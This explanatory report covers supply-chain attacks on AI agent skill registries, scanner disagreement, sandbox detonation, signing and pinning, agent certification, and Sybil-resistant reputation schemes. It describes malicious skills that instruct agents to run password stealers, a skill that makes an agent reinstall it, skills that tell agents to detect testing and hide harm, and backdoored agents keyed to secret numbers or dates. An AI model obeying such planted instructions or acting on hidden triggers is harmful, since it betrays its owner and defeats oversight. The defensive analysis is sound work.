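Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two used the ClawHavoc trick of a fake prerequisite, and one of those had a passing verdict. A third delivered known malware but still evaded the scanners. A fourth claimed to compare banks and brokers, but it gave users links that earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommended products after installation. The fifth drew agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency token. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

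The fourth skill is the closest to the threat the café owner faces. It contained no virus, and its users may well have received the comparison they asked for, but they couldn't trust it.

### One skill through the pipeline

By June 2026 ClawHub had added another scanner and an AI reviewer. OpenClaw describes the new pipeline in a blog post, and Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, give more detail. Suppose that an unknown publisher submits the café's quote-comparison skill, which consists of a page of instructions and a short script:

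1. The publisher uploads the files or links to their source.
2. A static analyser searches the text and code for dangerous patterns without running anything. It would look for commands that execute downloaded code, for example, or for attempts to read stored passwords.
3. VirusTotal passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones.
4. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, performs a semantic analysis. It uses fixed rules and a language model to compare the skill's instructions and abilities with its declared purpose. A skill for comparing quotes has no obvious reason to email invoices to its author. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and do not block a skill automatically.
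5. ClawScan, an AI reviewer that runs on an OpenAI model, weighs the three results together with the skill's origin and moderation history. It gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, and produces a "skill card" listing the publisher, the skill's abilities and the findings.
6. The registry would then sign the approved version, so that anyone could detect a later alteration. In mid-2026 this step was only a proposal.

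Every step can run without a human reviewer, which is how the registry copes with thousands of new versions a day.

### Why the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation, compared the three scanners' results on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026. They had expected substantial overlap. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection.

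| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Share of all skills it flagged | Share of the 25,504 "suspicious" skills | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and known malware | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

The 81.9% figure makes the disagreement look a little worse than it is. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills and the other scanners less than 8% each, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have had a match. It accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. VirusTotal and the static analyser are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. They still agreed very little, with 586 skills flagged by both when about 340 would be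 expected by chance.

Koc and colleagues explain that scanners can give different results for the same skill because they examine different things. VirusTotal may detect a password stealer in a skill's files even if the documentation is faultless. SkillSpector may flag instructions that demand access to a whole mailbox, even if no file contains malware. Its flags often show how much damage a skill could do, not whether anyone intends damage. One skill, which copies meeting notes to the user's computer through the user's existing login, received a SkillSpector risk score of 100 and a clean verdict. Koc and colleagues consider both correct. Another skill, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer to control a television device, received a suspicious verdict because its documentation did not properly disclose ways of sending commands.

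A registry therefore can't simply choose the best scanner. If it blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would lose more than half its catalogue. If it blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would stop at most 14 of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. The registry could warn users instead of blocking skills, but a warning on every suspicious skill would cover 37.8% of the catalogue. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that software developers routinely ignore security warnings, and people who aren't developers, such as café owners, are unlikely to be more careful.

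ClawScan's verdicts are also not a reliable standard for grading the scanners. A language model produced the verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so a scanner may agree with a verdict because its own result influenced it. For 50 of the 206 skills it called malicious, no scanner had flagged anything, and ClawScan relied on the skill's origin and other context. "Malicious" also covers breaches of policy. One skill in this group openly helped users get past websites' bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of the disputed cases. Until that is done, the number of malicious skills among the 41,743 rated "clean" is unknown.

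### Running a skill in a sandbox

None of these scanners fully observes what a skill does when an agent uses it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by disguising 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub without changing their effects. Each of eight scanners missed over 90% of the disguised versions. The eight did not include ClawHub's complete pipeline, but they use similar methods.

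Ji and colleagues propose instead to run each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting harm. Their system, SkillDetonate, gives the skill to an ordinary agent and records what happens. If the café's skill tried to read a saved password, SkillDetonate would supply a marked dummy value. It would then follow the mark through files, programs and the agent's own text, even if the skill encoded the data along the way. The system raises an alarm when it detects an attempt to send marked data to an unapproved address, a write outside permitted folders, or a program run from an untrusted source. Some skills create further instructions while they run, and SkillDetonate tests these by passing them to the agent as well.

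Ji and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered. Without the tracking of marked data, false alarms on harmless skills rose from 2% to 16%, because such skills also read sensitive files and use the network. Without the step that tests newly created instructions, detection of skills that hide their contents until they run fell from 95% to 30%.

SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of malicious skills in a benchmark of 150, each tested in its original form and in two disguised forms, and raised false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. It also detected 87% of the 622 malicious skills from real registries that could run in its sandbox. Another 81 could not run, and counting them as misses lowers the rate to about 77%. A widely used static scanner from Cisco detected 98.6% of the undisguised real skills, but only 10.1% after one kind of disguise. SkillDetonate's steadier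 performance is more useful for a registry whose attackers can read the scanner's rules and adapt.

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed went undetected because the test agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. A more obedient agent on a customer's computer might follow it. Other skills needed a server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute time limit.

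A quote-comparison skill that always ranks one seller first would probably pass as well. It can do this without reading secrets or writing anything in the wrong place, so it breaks neither of SkillDetonate's rules. To catch it, a tester would have to supply quotes with a known best answer and check the ranking. Each kind of skill would need a different test.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when few skills are malicious. Suppose ClawHub ran SkillDetonate on all 67,453 skills, that the 206 malicious verdicts were correct and complete, and that the benchmark's error rates held:

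| | Malicious skills | Other skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 199 | 1,345 | 1,544 |
| No alarm | 7 | 65,902 | 65,909 |
| Total | 206 | 67,247 | 67,453 |

In the later collection, where 0.3% of skills were malicious, SkillDetonate would find nearly all the malicious skills, but only 199 of its 1,544 alarms, about 13%, would be correct. Its alarms would have been correct much more often on the ClawHub that Koi audited, because 341 of the 2,857 skills there, about 12%, were malicious. It would have raised about 330 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 87% would have been correct.

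The lower share, 0.3%, is plausible. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills and blocked over 3,000 as malicious, or roughly one in 300. Scanning may have helped a lot on ClawHub, but the drop from 12% to 0.3% doesn't measure its effect, because Koi's researcher validated every finding, while the later figure rests on automated verdicts about a much larger registry.

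The 2% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from three errors in 150 tests, apparently on 50 harmless skills in three forms each. Even if all 150 tests were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. The share of ClawHub alarms that are correct could then range from 5% (at the highest rate) to 42% (at the lowest).

How much this matters depends on what ClawHub does after an alarm. If it automatically banned the publisher, it would punish almost seven innocent publishers for every guilty one. If it had a person review each alarm instead, one reviewer spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,544 alarms would finish in about ten weeks. That is a reasonable workload, and far smaller than reviewing all 25,504 suspicious skills.

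Computing time isn't a serious obstacle either. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so the whole collection would take four months on one machine but little more than a day on a hundred. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a first filter that needs little computing. For that to work, the filter should block obvious malware and pass everything else to the sandbox, because if the registry sent only flagged skills there, any malicious skill the scanners missed would never get the better test.

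### Changes after the review

A skill can change after it has been reviewed. The security firm AIR demonstrated this with a harmless fake skill for building web pages. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill directed agents to follow setup instructions on an outside web page that AIR controlled. At first the page led to the genuine documentation of a Google product, and every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill. One published audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated the skill safe and mistook AIR's web address for the vendor's.

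AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and got it into a GitHub collection, where it benefited from the collection's 36,000 "stars", or endorsements. Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. Agents that followed the new instructions ran a script that sent their owner's email address to AIR. The firm says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The weakness is real even if the number is wrong, though. Another firm, Trail of Bits, had defeated ClawHub's detector and several other scanners three weeks earlier, according to The Hacker News.

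Criminals exploited the same gap in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. On 5 July, copies of skills from a genuine project appeared there under a lookalike name. The copies were harmless at first and began to accumulate installs. On 11 July, the publisher added setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

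By then the registry's counters showed over 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. This figure is not a count of victims, because the counters do not record unique users, the total combines several related skills, and some installs took place before the skills turned malicious. Zenity does not know how many people the attackers robbed.

The same publisher also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public directory of Python software. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for 22 days after the change. The comparison is a little unfair to skills.sh, because the PyPI packages contained the stealing program and the skills only told agents to fetch it. Still, it suggests that a registry benefits greatly when independent researchers watch every new upload.

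Registries can also rescan after admission, as ClawHub does daily. A daily scan should detect changed files, though up to a day late. It would not have helped in the AIR test unless the scanner had also checked the outside page, and even then the page's owner would have controlled what the scanner found there.

### Signing and version pinning

ClawHub's proposed signing step would address part of this problem. The registry would compute a fingerprint of the files it reviewed and sign it. The café's agent could then check, before installing the skill and ideally before every use, that its own copy matches. Version pinning complements this. The owner tells the agent to keep the reviewed version and to refuse any update until somebody has approved it. How much the two measures help depends on what goes wrong:

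| What goes wrong | Signature by the registry | Version pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the files after the review | Reveals the change | Reveals the change if the pin includes a fingerprint |
| The publisher releases a malicious update | Helps only if the registry reviews the update properly before signing | Protects people who already have the earlier version |
| An outside page changes, as in the AIR test | No help | No help unless the pin covers the page |
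| The skill was malicious from the start and passed the review | No help | Keeps the malicious version in place |

In the Zenity case, an owner who had pinned the 5 July version would have kept a harmless skill, but a customer who arrived on 12 July would have pinned the malicious one. A publisher's signature would have protected neither, because the publisher was the attacker. One of the two PyPI packages had gone through an authenticated release process, which correctly recorded where the package came from. But the publisher had prepared the released files by hand, and they did not match the harmless public source code.

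Owners can record fingerprints without waiting for the registry to do so. Openclaw Signet, a third-party skill, does this for the skills already on a machine. ClawHub warns in its audit of the skill that if the owner records the fingerprints after an attack, later checks will accept the wrong version.

Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody approves them, and Ji and colleagues note that checking fingerprints before every run would break skills that update themselves. The café owner could accept that for one skill, but a company with several hundred would need someone to handle the approvals.

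Tools that run on somebody else's server are harder to pin. An agent that uses a currency converter over MCP sees the tool's description and its answers, but never the program that produces them. A signature on the description shows whether the description has been edited, but the operator can still replace the program without changing the description. Voice assistants had the same problem years ago. Koc and colleagues cite a study of over 90,000 Alexa skills, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. Limiting what the agent sends is therefore especially important for remote tools.

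### Why delisting does not uninstall

When a registry delists a skill, copies remain on the machines of everyone who has installed it, and often in other collections. After the Zenity case, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that users still had to remove the skills by hand, which they could do only if they had heard about the problem.

Removing the skill may not be enough. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes another skill Zenity found, which instructed the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Unit 42 found that some early malicious skills on ClawHub left behind software that kept running after the skill was removed. Removing a skill also doesn't make stolen passwords safe again. Zenity advises owners to treat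 the machine as compromised if the malware ran, and to change every password and key the agent could reach if they can't rule that out.

As well as delisting malicious skills, a registry could publish their fingerprints in a list that agents check before each use. Koi offers a similar tool for ClawHub that compares the skills on a machine with Koi's database of malicious ones. As with revoked credentials, an agent would only know about skills withdrawn before its last check, and an attacker can give a skill a new fingerprint by changing it slightly.

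Automatically deleting withdrawn skills would work faster, but it would give the registry power over software on other people's machines, and deleting a harmless skill by mistake would break every agent that relied on it. Since many alarms may be false, it seems better for the agent to suspend a withdrawn skill and ask the agent's owner what to do.

### Certifying whole agents

A marketplace might want to examine the seller's agent as well as the skills it uses. To certify an agent, an independent party tests it against stated requirements and signs a record of the result. The record could include the tested version's model, instructions and tools, how often the agent completed orders correctly, whether it kept to its spending limit, and how it responded to a particular set of prompt injections. The certifier could also check that the operator keeps logs and answers complaints. This would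 help the café owner, who otherwise knows nothing about how the seller's agent behaves.

Even perfect test results support only limited conclusions. Suppose a certifier runs 3,000 simulated sales and the seller's agent cheats in none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the certifier can be 95% confident that the agent cheats in fewer than one sale in 1,000. In a market with a million sales a month, that still allows for almost 1,000 frauds a month. The calculation also assumes that real sales resemble the simulated ones.

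A malicious developer can build an agent that behaves well in tests and misbehaves only under a condition the testers are unlikely to try. For example, a café owner's agent might obey any seller whose message contains a certain eight-digit number. A tester who tried a million different numbers would have a 1% chance of finding the right one, but the developer's accomplice would already know it. The condition can also be as simple as a date, so an agent set to start cheating on 1 December would pass every test for cheating in November.

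Ji and colleagues accept that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour. They relate this to a classical result in computer science, that no program can detect all malware without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then behaves well if classed as malicious and does harm if classed as safe. The detector would be wrong in either case, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

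This rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it's still possible to prove some properties of a particular system. If the surrounding software gives an agent no network connection, the agent can't send the invoices anywhere, whatever its model outputs. Limiting what an agent can do may therefore give firmer assurance than testing how it behaves.

Language models make testing harder still, because a malicious skill can contain instructions for the agent to work out whether it is being tested and, if so, to hide the harmful behaviour. Ji and colleagues suggest making sandboxes more realistic, repeating each test with different wording, and training a special agent to follow every instruction it finds. These measures would make harmful behaviour harder to hide, but they can't prove that a skill has none.

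With a hosted agent, the café owner also cannot directly tell whether the certified version is the one answering. The seller could submit a careful agent for testing and then deploy a dishonest one. To check for this, a certifier could occasionally pose as an ordinary customer, as mystery shoppers do in restaurants. This would also make it harder for the seller's agent to recognise the test.

A certificate can also become out of date if the operator switches to a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions, or if the agent installs a skill or stores something misleading in its memory. Testing each skill separately doesn't show how they behave together, and an agent with ten skills has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Some of the skills that Zenity examined looked harmless but directed the agent to another skill that led to the malware. Attackers also change their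 methods. ESET's count of skills blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, and a test suite from January would have missed any new methods in the later ones.

A certificate should name the exact version, the tests and the date, and it should lapse when an important component changes or a fixed period ends. If certificates lapse too often, certification becomes unworkable. For example, an agent whose model changes every month can never hold a valid certificate if each examination takes six weeks. Certifiers could repeat automated tests after every change and save the slower expert examination for large changes. They would then have to decide which changes count as large, and certifiers paid by the developer would be tempted to classify few changes that way.

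## Reputation scores and fake identities

Even if the seller's agent carries a credential from a real company and runs only reviewed skills, the café owner won't know whether the company usually delivers. On eBay or Amazon, a buyer would check the seller's ratings, and several groups are building similar rating systems for agents. Ratings don't require an inspector, and a busy market produces thousands of them. Their main weakness is that a seller can rate itself under other names.

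### Reputation and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand over tasks, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is a private threshold that a principal sets for a particular task. A seller with 200 completed orders might meet the café owner's threshold for a $50 box of napkins but not for a $3,000 order paid in advance. A registry can publish the seller's record, but each principal has to decide whether that record is good enough for the task.

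An agent's reputation record can take several forms. One is a ledger that lists every completed task and that nobody can edit afterwards. Another is a portfolio of signed statements in which other agents vouch for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. A third is a score for how the agent works, such as how clearly it explains its reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation in a simple ledger by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. False entries in a permanent ledger also stay there, so its value depends on who can write in it.

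### Why fake identities are hard to stop

Some networks guard against faulty computers by asking several computers the same question and comparing the answers. This fails if one computer can answer under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that these attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

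A network without an authority to verify identities could test participants instead, for example by making each one solve a puzzle that takes a computer an hour. This works only if all participants have about equal computing power and take the test at the same time. Otherwise, a company with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary user could pass as a hundred users, and anyone allowed to take the tests one after another could pass as any number of users.

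A central authority must ensure that each participant gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offers no method for doing this, and in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. The authority must also discover and revoke lost and stolen identities. Proof of personhood is an attempt to limit each person to one identity without exposing their name.

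Extra names also let a cheat escape a bad record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick argue that if a cheat can return under a clean name, other traders can't safely treat a clean name well. They have to make newcomers prove themselves on terms poor enough that a cheat would lose more by starting again than the cheating gained. Honest newcomers face the same terms because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. In Friedman and Resnick's model, no other arrangement produces substantially more cooperation as long as names are free and replaceable.

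To deter a $3,000 fraud, a new identity has to cost about $3,000 in fees and lost profit. An honest newcomer with a 10% profit margin would have to give up the profit on $30,000 worth of cups to pay that much. Friedman and Resnick suggested free identities that each person can obtain only once, which again requires somebody to issue them.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that a large class of scoring formulas cannot pick out the honest ratings. As Traupman summarises the result, any system with symmetric reputation is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A symmetric system computes scores only from the pattern of who rated whom, so renaming the participants would not change the scores. An average of all ratings and a count of satisfied customers are both symmetric.

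Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, and one of them has the top score. An attacker creates 1,000 fake agents and has them rate one another in exactly the same pattern as the real ones. One of the fakes now has the same position in the fake group as the top agent has in the real one. A symmetric formula scores agents only by the pattern of ratings, so it must give both the same score. This argument assumes that the attacker can create enough identities and make them rate one another freely.

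Asymmetric formulas avoid the problem by starting from a particular participant. If a score for the café owner begins with sellers the owner has already dealt with, the copy of the market doesn't help the attacker, because nothing connects it to those sellers. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric formulas resist Sybils. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later proposed stricter requirements for systems in which participants do work for one another.

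A reputation system that treats every agent as independent could be badly wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat it, because one person can run many agents. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Those owners may have had harmless reasons for running so many.

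### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

The largest open experiment with agent ratings is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent. The software accepts ratings from any account except those of the agent's registered owner or operator, so an owner can rate their own agent by using another account.

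*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every agent registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each reviewer's account back to whoever first funded it. A new blockchain account needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

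| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

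A common funder suggests, but doesn't prove, that one person controls the accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a single account, who would then all appear to have the same funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but an exchange can pay customers from an ordinary account. Platforms that set up accounts for their users could cause the same error. Xiong and colleagues give no false-positive rate in their main analysis, and they call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns.

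The method can also miss Sybils. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. This pattern is hard to explain innocently, but the main method ignores smart-contract funders, so the shared funding alone would not have flagged the accounts.

Other groups are harder to interpret. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. About 73% of these ratings gave a score of exactly 70, which seems an unlikely choice for promoting an agent. For agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings typically lowered the displayed score by about nine points on BNB Smart Chain and raised it by 11 on Ethereum. The BNB reviewers might have been attacking competitors, but an automated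 testing service would leave similar traces. The flagged shares are therefore better evidence that reviewers were not independent than that they were dishonest.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there commonly use, to anyone. So even if every flagged reviewer were a separate honest person, the café owner would have little reason to believe that they had bought anything from the agents they rated.

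The standard's designers warn in the specification that fake identities (Sybils) can distort unfiltered averages, and they leave filtering to outside services. But Xiong and colleagues say the services meant to establish which reviewers are credible don't yet exist. Scores are also hard to compare because some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5, some use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars.

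### What it costs to change a score

ERC-8004 sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme rating can move an average to almost any value. A registry can prevent this by capping ratings at 100. Suppose it does, and a seller's agent has nine honest ratings of 60. The seller wants an average of 90 because the café's agent won't buy from it below that.

An agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) fake ratings of 100, rounded up, to reach an average of *t*. Here that is 9 × 30/10, or 27. The 36 ratings then total 3,240 points, 540 from honest reviewers and 2,700 from fake ones, for an average of exactly 90. At the median cost on Base, the seller pays about seven cents.

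Statisticians often use a median instead of a mean when they worry about extreme values. The median is the middle rating once all of them are in order. It handles a single fake rating well but fails suddenly when fake ratings outnumber honest ones:

| Fake ratings of 100 | Cost on Base | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | $0.003 | 64 | 60 |
| 5 | $0.014 | 74 | 60 |
| 9 | $0.024 | 80 | 80 |
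| 10 | $0.027 | 81 | 100 |
| 27 | $0.073 | 90 | 100 |

With ten fake ratings the median jumps to 100, so in this example the median is easier to manipulate than the mean. A median protects against one careless or malicious reviewer, but a Sybil attacker can easily create enough fake identities to outnumber the honest reviewers.

The cost of faking a score rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. With 900 honest ratings of 60, the seller would need 2,700 fakes to bring the mean to 90, which would cost about $7. Copying a whole market, as in Cheng and Friedman's argument, would mean reproducing all 122,798 ratings on Base, which would cost only about $330 plus the fees for registering the copied agents.

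Charging for ratings would help only if the charge were very high. The registry would have to charge about $111 per rating to make 27 fake ratings cost as much as a $3,000 fraud earns, and few honest customers would pay that to review a box of cups. A deposit that reviewers get back unless somebody successfully disputes the rating would discourage them less. Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar, but somebody would have to settle the disputes.

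So far, the sums to be gained in these markets are also small. Among agents on Base whose payments the study could trace, the median agent had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but still little incentive for fraud. The study did not establish whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money. The danger would be greater if agents started to rely on the same scores for $3,000 orders.

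Xiong and colleagues also recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, which would exclude the many reviewers who never bought anything. This would do less against a determined seller, who can pay itself from a second account and lose only the fee. A payment is therefore good evidence only if the attacker doesn't control the recipient.

### Rating sellers by the flow of payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a rating system on that idea. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. Anduin uses payments already recorded on public blockchains, not reviews, to compute a separate rating for every pair of buyer and seller, starting from providers the buyer has paid before.

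Suppose the café owner has paid two known providers, $6 to A and $4 to B. The owner has never dealt with a certain cup seller, but a bakery and a hotel have. The bakery has also paid A, and the hotel has also paid B. Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid, and asks how much trust could flow from the café to the cup seller:

| Route to the cup seller | Café paid the provider | Other buyer paid the provider | Other buyer paid the cup seller | Trust that gets through |
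|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A and the bakery | $6 | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| Through B and the hotel | $4 | $8 | $9 | $4 |

Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the cup seller's rating is $7. Routes that share a pipe have to split its capacity. Mathematicians call the largest total that can get through a network its maximum flow.

Two limits follow from a standard theorem, which states that the maximum flow can't exceed the combined width of any set of pipes that separates the start from the end. First, the two pipes leaving the café have a combined width of $10, so no seller can have a rating above $10 with this buyer, however many real or fake customers it has.

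The other limit concerns an attacker who owns a dishonest seller and any number of fake buyers. The fake buyers can pay the dishonest seller as much as they like, because the money stays with the attacker. But trust from the café can reach the fake buyers only through payments they have made to A or B, so the attacker has to pay honest businesses at least a dollar for every dollar of trust. If those payments total $5, the dishonest seller's rating is at most $5, even if the payments are divided among a thousand fake buyers, because the combined width is still $5.

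The proof assumes that the attacker controls no provider the buyer already knows and that no honest buyer has paid the dishonest seller. If the attacker owned B, fake buyers could pay B without losing anything, and the dishonest seller could get a $4 rating for little more than transaction fees. This is a real concern in a market where half the payments are a cent or less and an attacker could become a "known provider" by selling something trivial. Because of the second assumption, the proof doesn't cover sellers who do honest business first and cheat later.

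The attacker's cost may also be lower than it looks. Anduin treats money paid to an honest provider as lost, but the attacker might be able to use or resell the service it receives. Because Anduin rates sellers separately for each buyer, the same $5 payment to A can also earn trust with every buyer who has paid A.

### How well Anduin works

Ramji and colleagues tested the system on payments made through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests. Their data covered 157 days in 2026 and included 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. For 813 buyers who later paid a new provider, they checked whether Anduin had ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

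The plain maximum-flow rating performed poorly because it gave several sellers the same top score for 78% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues therefore designed a summed version, which lets each fellow customer use the buyer's pipes separately, and an amplified version, which widens the buyer's pipes when several fellow customers have paid the same candidate. They compared these with simpler methods:

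| Method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of reaching first place with all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Count a seller's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Reaching the top ten by customer count cost only $848. Counting customers looks more secure than that because the most popular seller had so many that overtaking it would take millions of fake payments. The amplified version predicted purchases about as well as counting shared customers and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Attacking it cost the equivalent of 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent.

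This is a useful improvement, but in the amplified version the buyer's own spending no longer caps the rating. The attacker still has to pay honest providers for every dollar of trust. If the attacker did control a known provider, however, each additional fake buyer would increase the amount of trust that could flow from the café, so the rating could grow without limit. A café owner would have to choose between the plain version, which keeps a firm cap on the rating, and the amplified version, which ranks sellers well.

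The costs are also low in absolute terms. Reaching first place with all 813 buyers cost an average of about $10 per buyer. Reaching it with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, cost $291. These costs may be enough protection in a market where the median payment is one cent, but they would not deter a seller who hopes to collect $3,000 from one café.

Predicting a buyer's next purchase also doesn't show whether the buyer will be satisfied. The payment records contain no complaints, so a prediction would count as correct even if the provider took the money and delivered nothing. The 813 buyers were also a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the data, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days.

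Anduin can't rate sellers for a buyer who has never paid anyone. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which means relying on somebody's vetting. One payment is then enough to produce some ratings. New sellers have a harder time, because Anduin can't rate a seller for a buyer until a customer who shares a provider with that buyer has paid the seller. For about 9% of the test buyers, the provider they chose next was not among those Anduin could rate.

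### Limiting payments by available trust

Anduin ranks sellers but leaves the buyer free to pay any amount. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to decide whether a payment can go ahead. A payment of $100 needs $100 of unused trust along paths from the buyer to the seller. Once the payment goes through, the system reserves that trust so that no other payment can use it, which stops the same trust from counting for many buyers at once.

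If the buyer gives positive feedback, the system releases the reserved trust and adds $100 to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. If the feedback is neutral, or the buyer gives none before a deadline, the system only releases the reserved trust. If the feedback is negative, the system destroys the reserved trust along the whole path.

If honest agents extend a total of $500 of trust to all the identities one attacker controls, their open payments to those identities can never exceed $500 at any one time, whether there are ten identities or 10,000. Zhang, Luo and Kate confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler policies, which added up positive feedback from everyone, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The cap follows from the design, so the simulations mostly show that the software implements it correctly.

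AgentValve starts with a set of participants, called TrustRoots, who are assumed to be honest. A new seller can buy trust from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A seller who wants $50 of trust pays $50, so creating many identities to steal $50 with each would earn nothing. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, the kind of cost that Friedman and Resnick predicted. A new buyer can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot without paying extra.

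Malicious buyers could also buy things and complain falsely to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve contains this damage by limiting the length of each path. If a path can have at most six links, every dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust between those agents.

The system's main practical weakness is that it rejects many legitimate payments. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between random pairs. Between 13% and 50% went through, depending on how many paths and links were allowed. The network had too little trust to complete 44% of the payments under any settings. The median link could carry only about $12, so a $3,000 order for cups would have had little chance. In a larger artificial network with six links per agent, nearly all payments succeeded under generous settings,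 but nobody knows whether real markets will become that well connected.

A typical payment between agents that already have direct trust in each other costs $0.04 to $0.21 in transaction fees at recent Ethereum prices. That is negligible for the café but far too much for someone buying data at a cent per request. Anduin is therefore better for choosing among providers of very cheap services, and AgentValve is better for larger payments.

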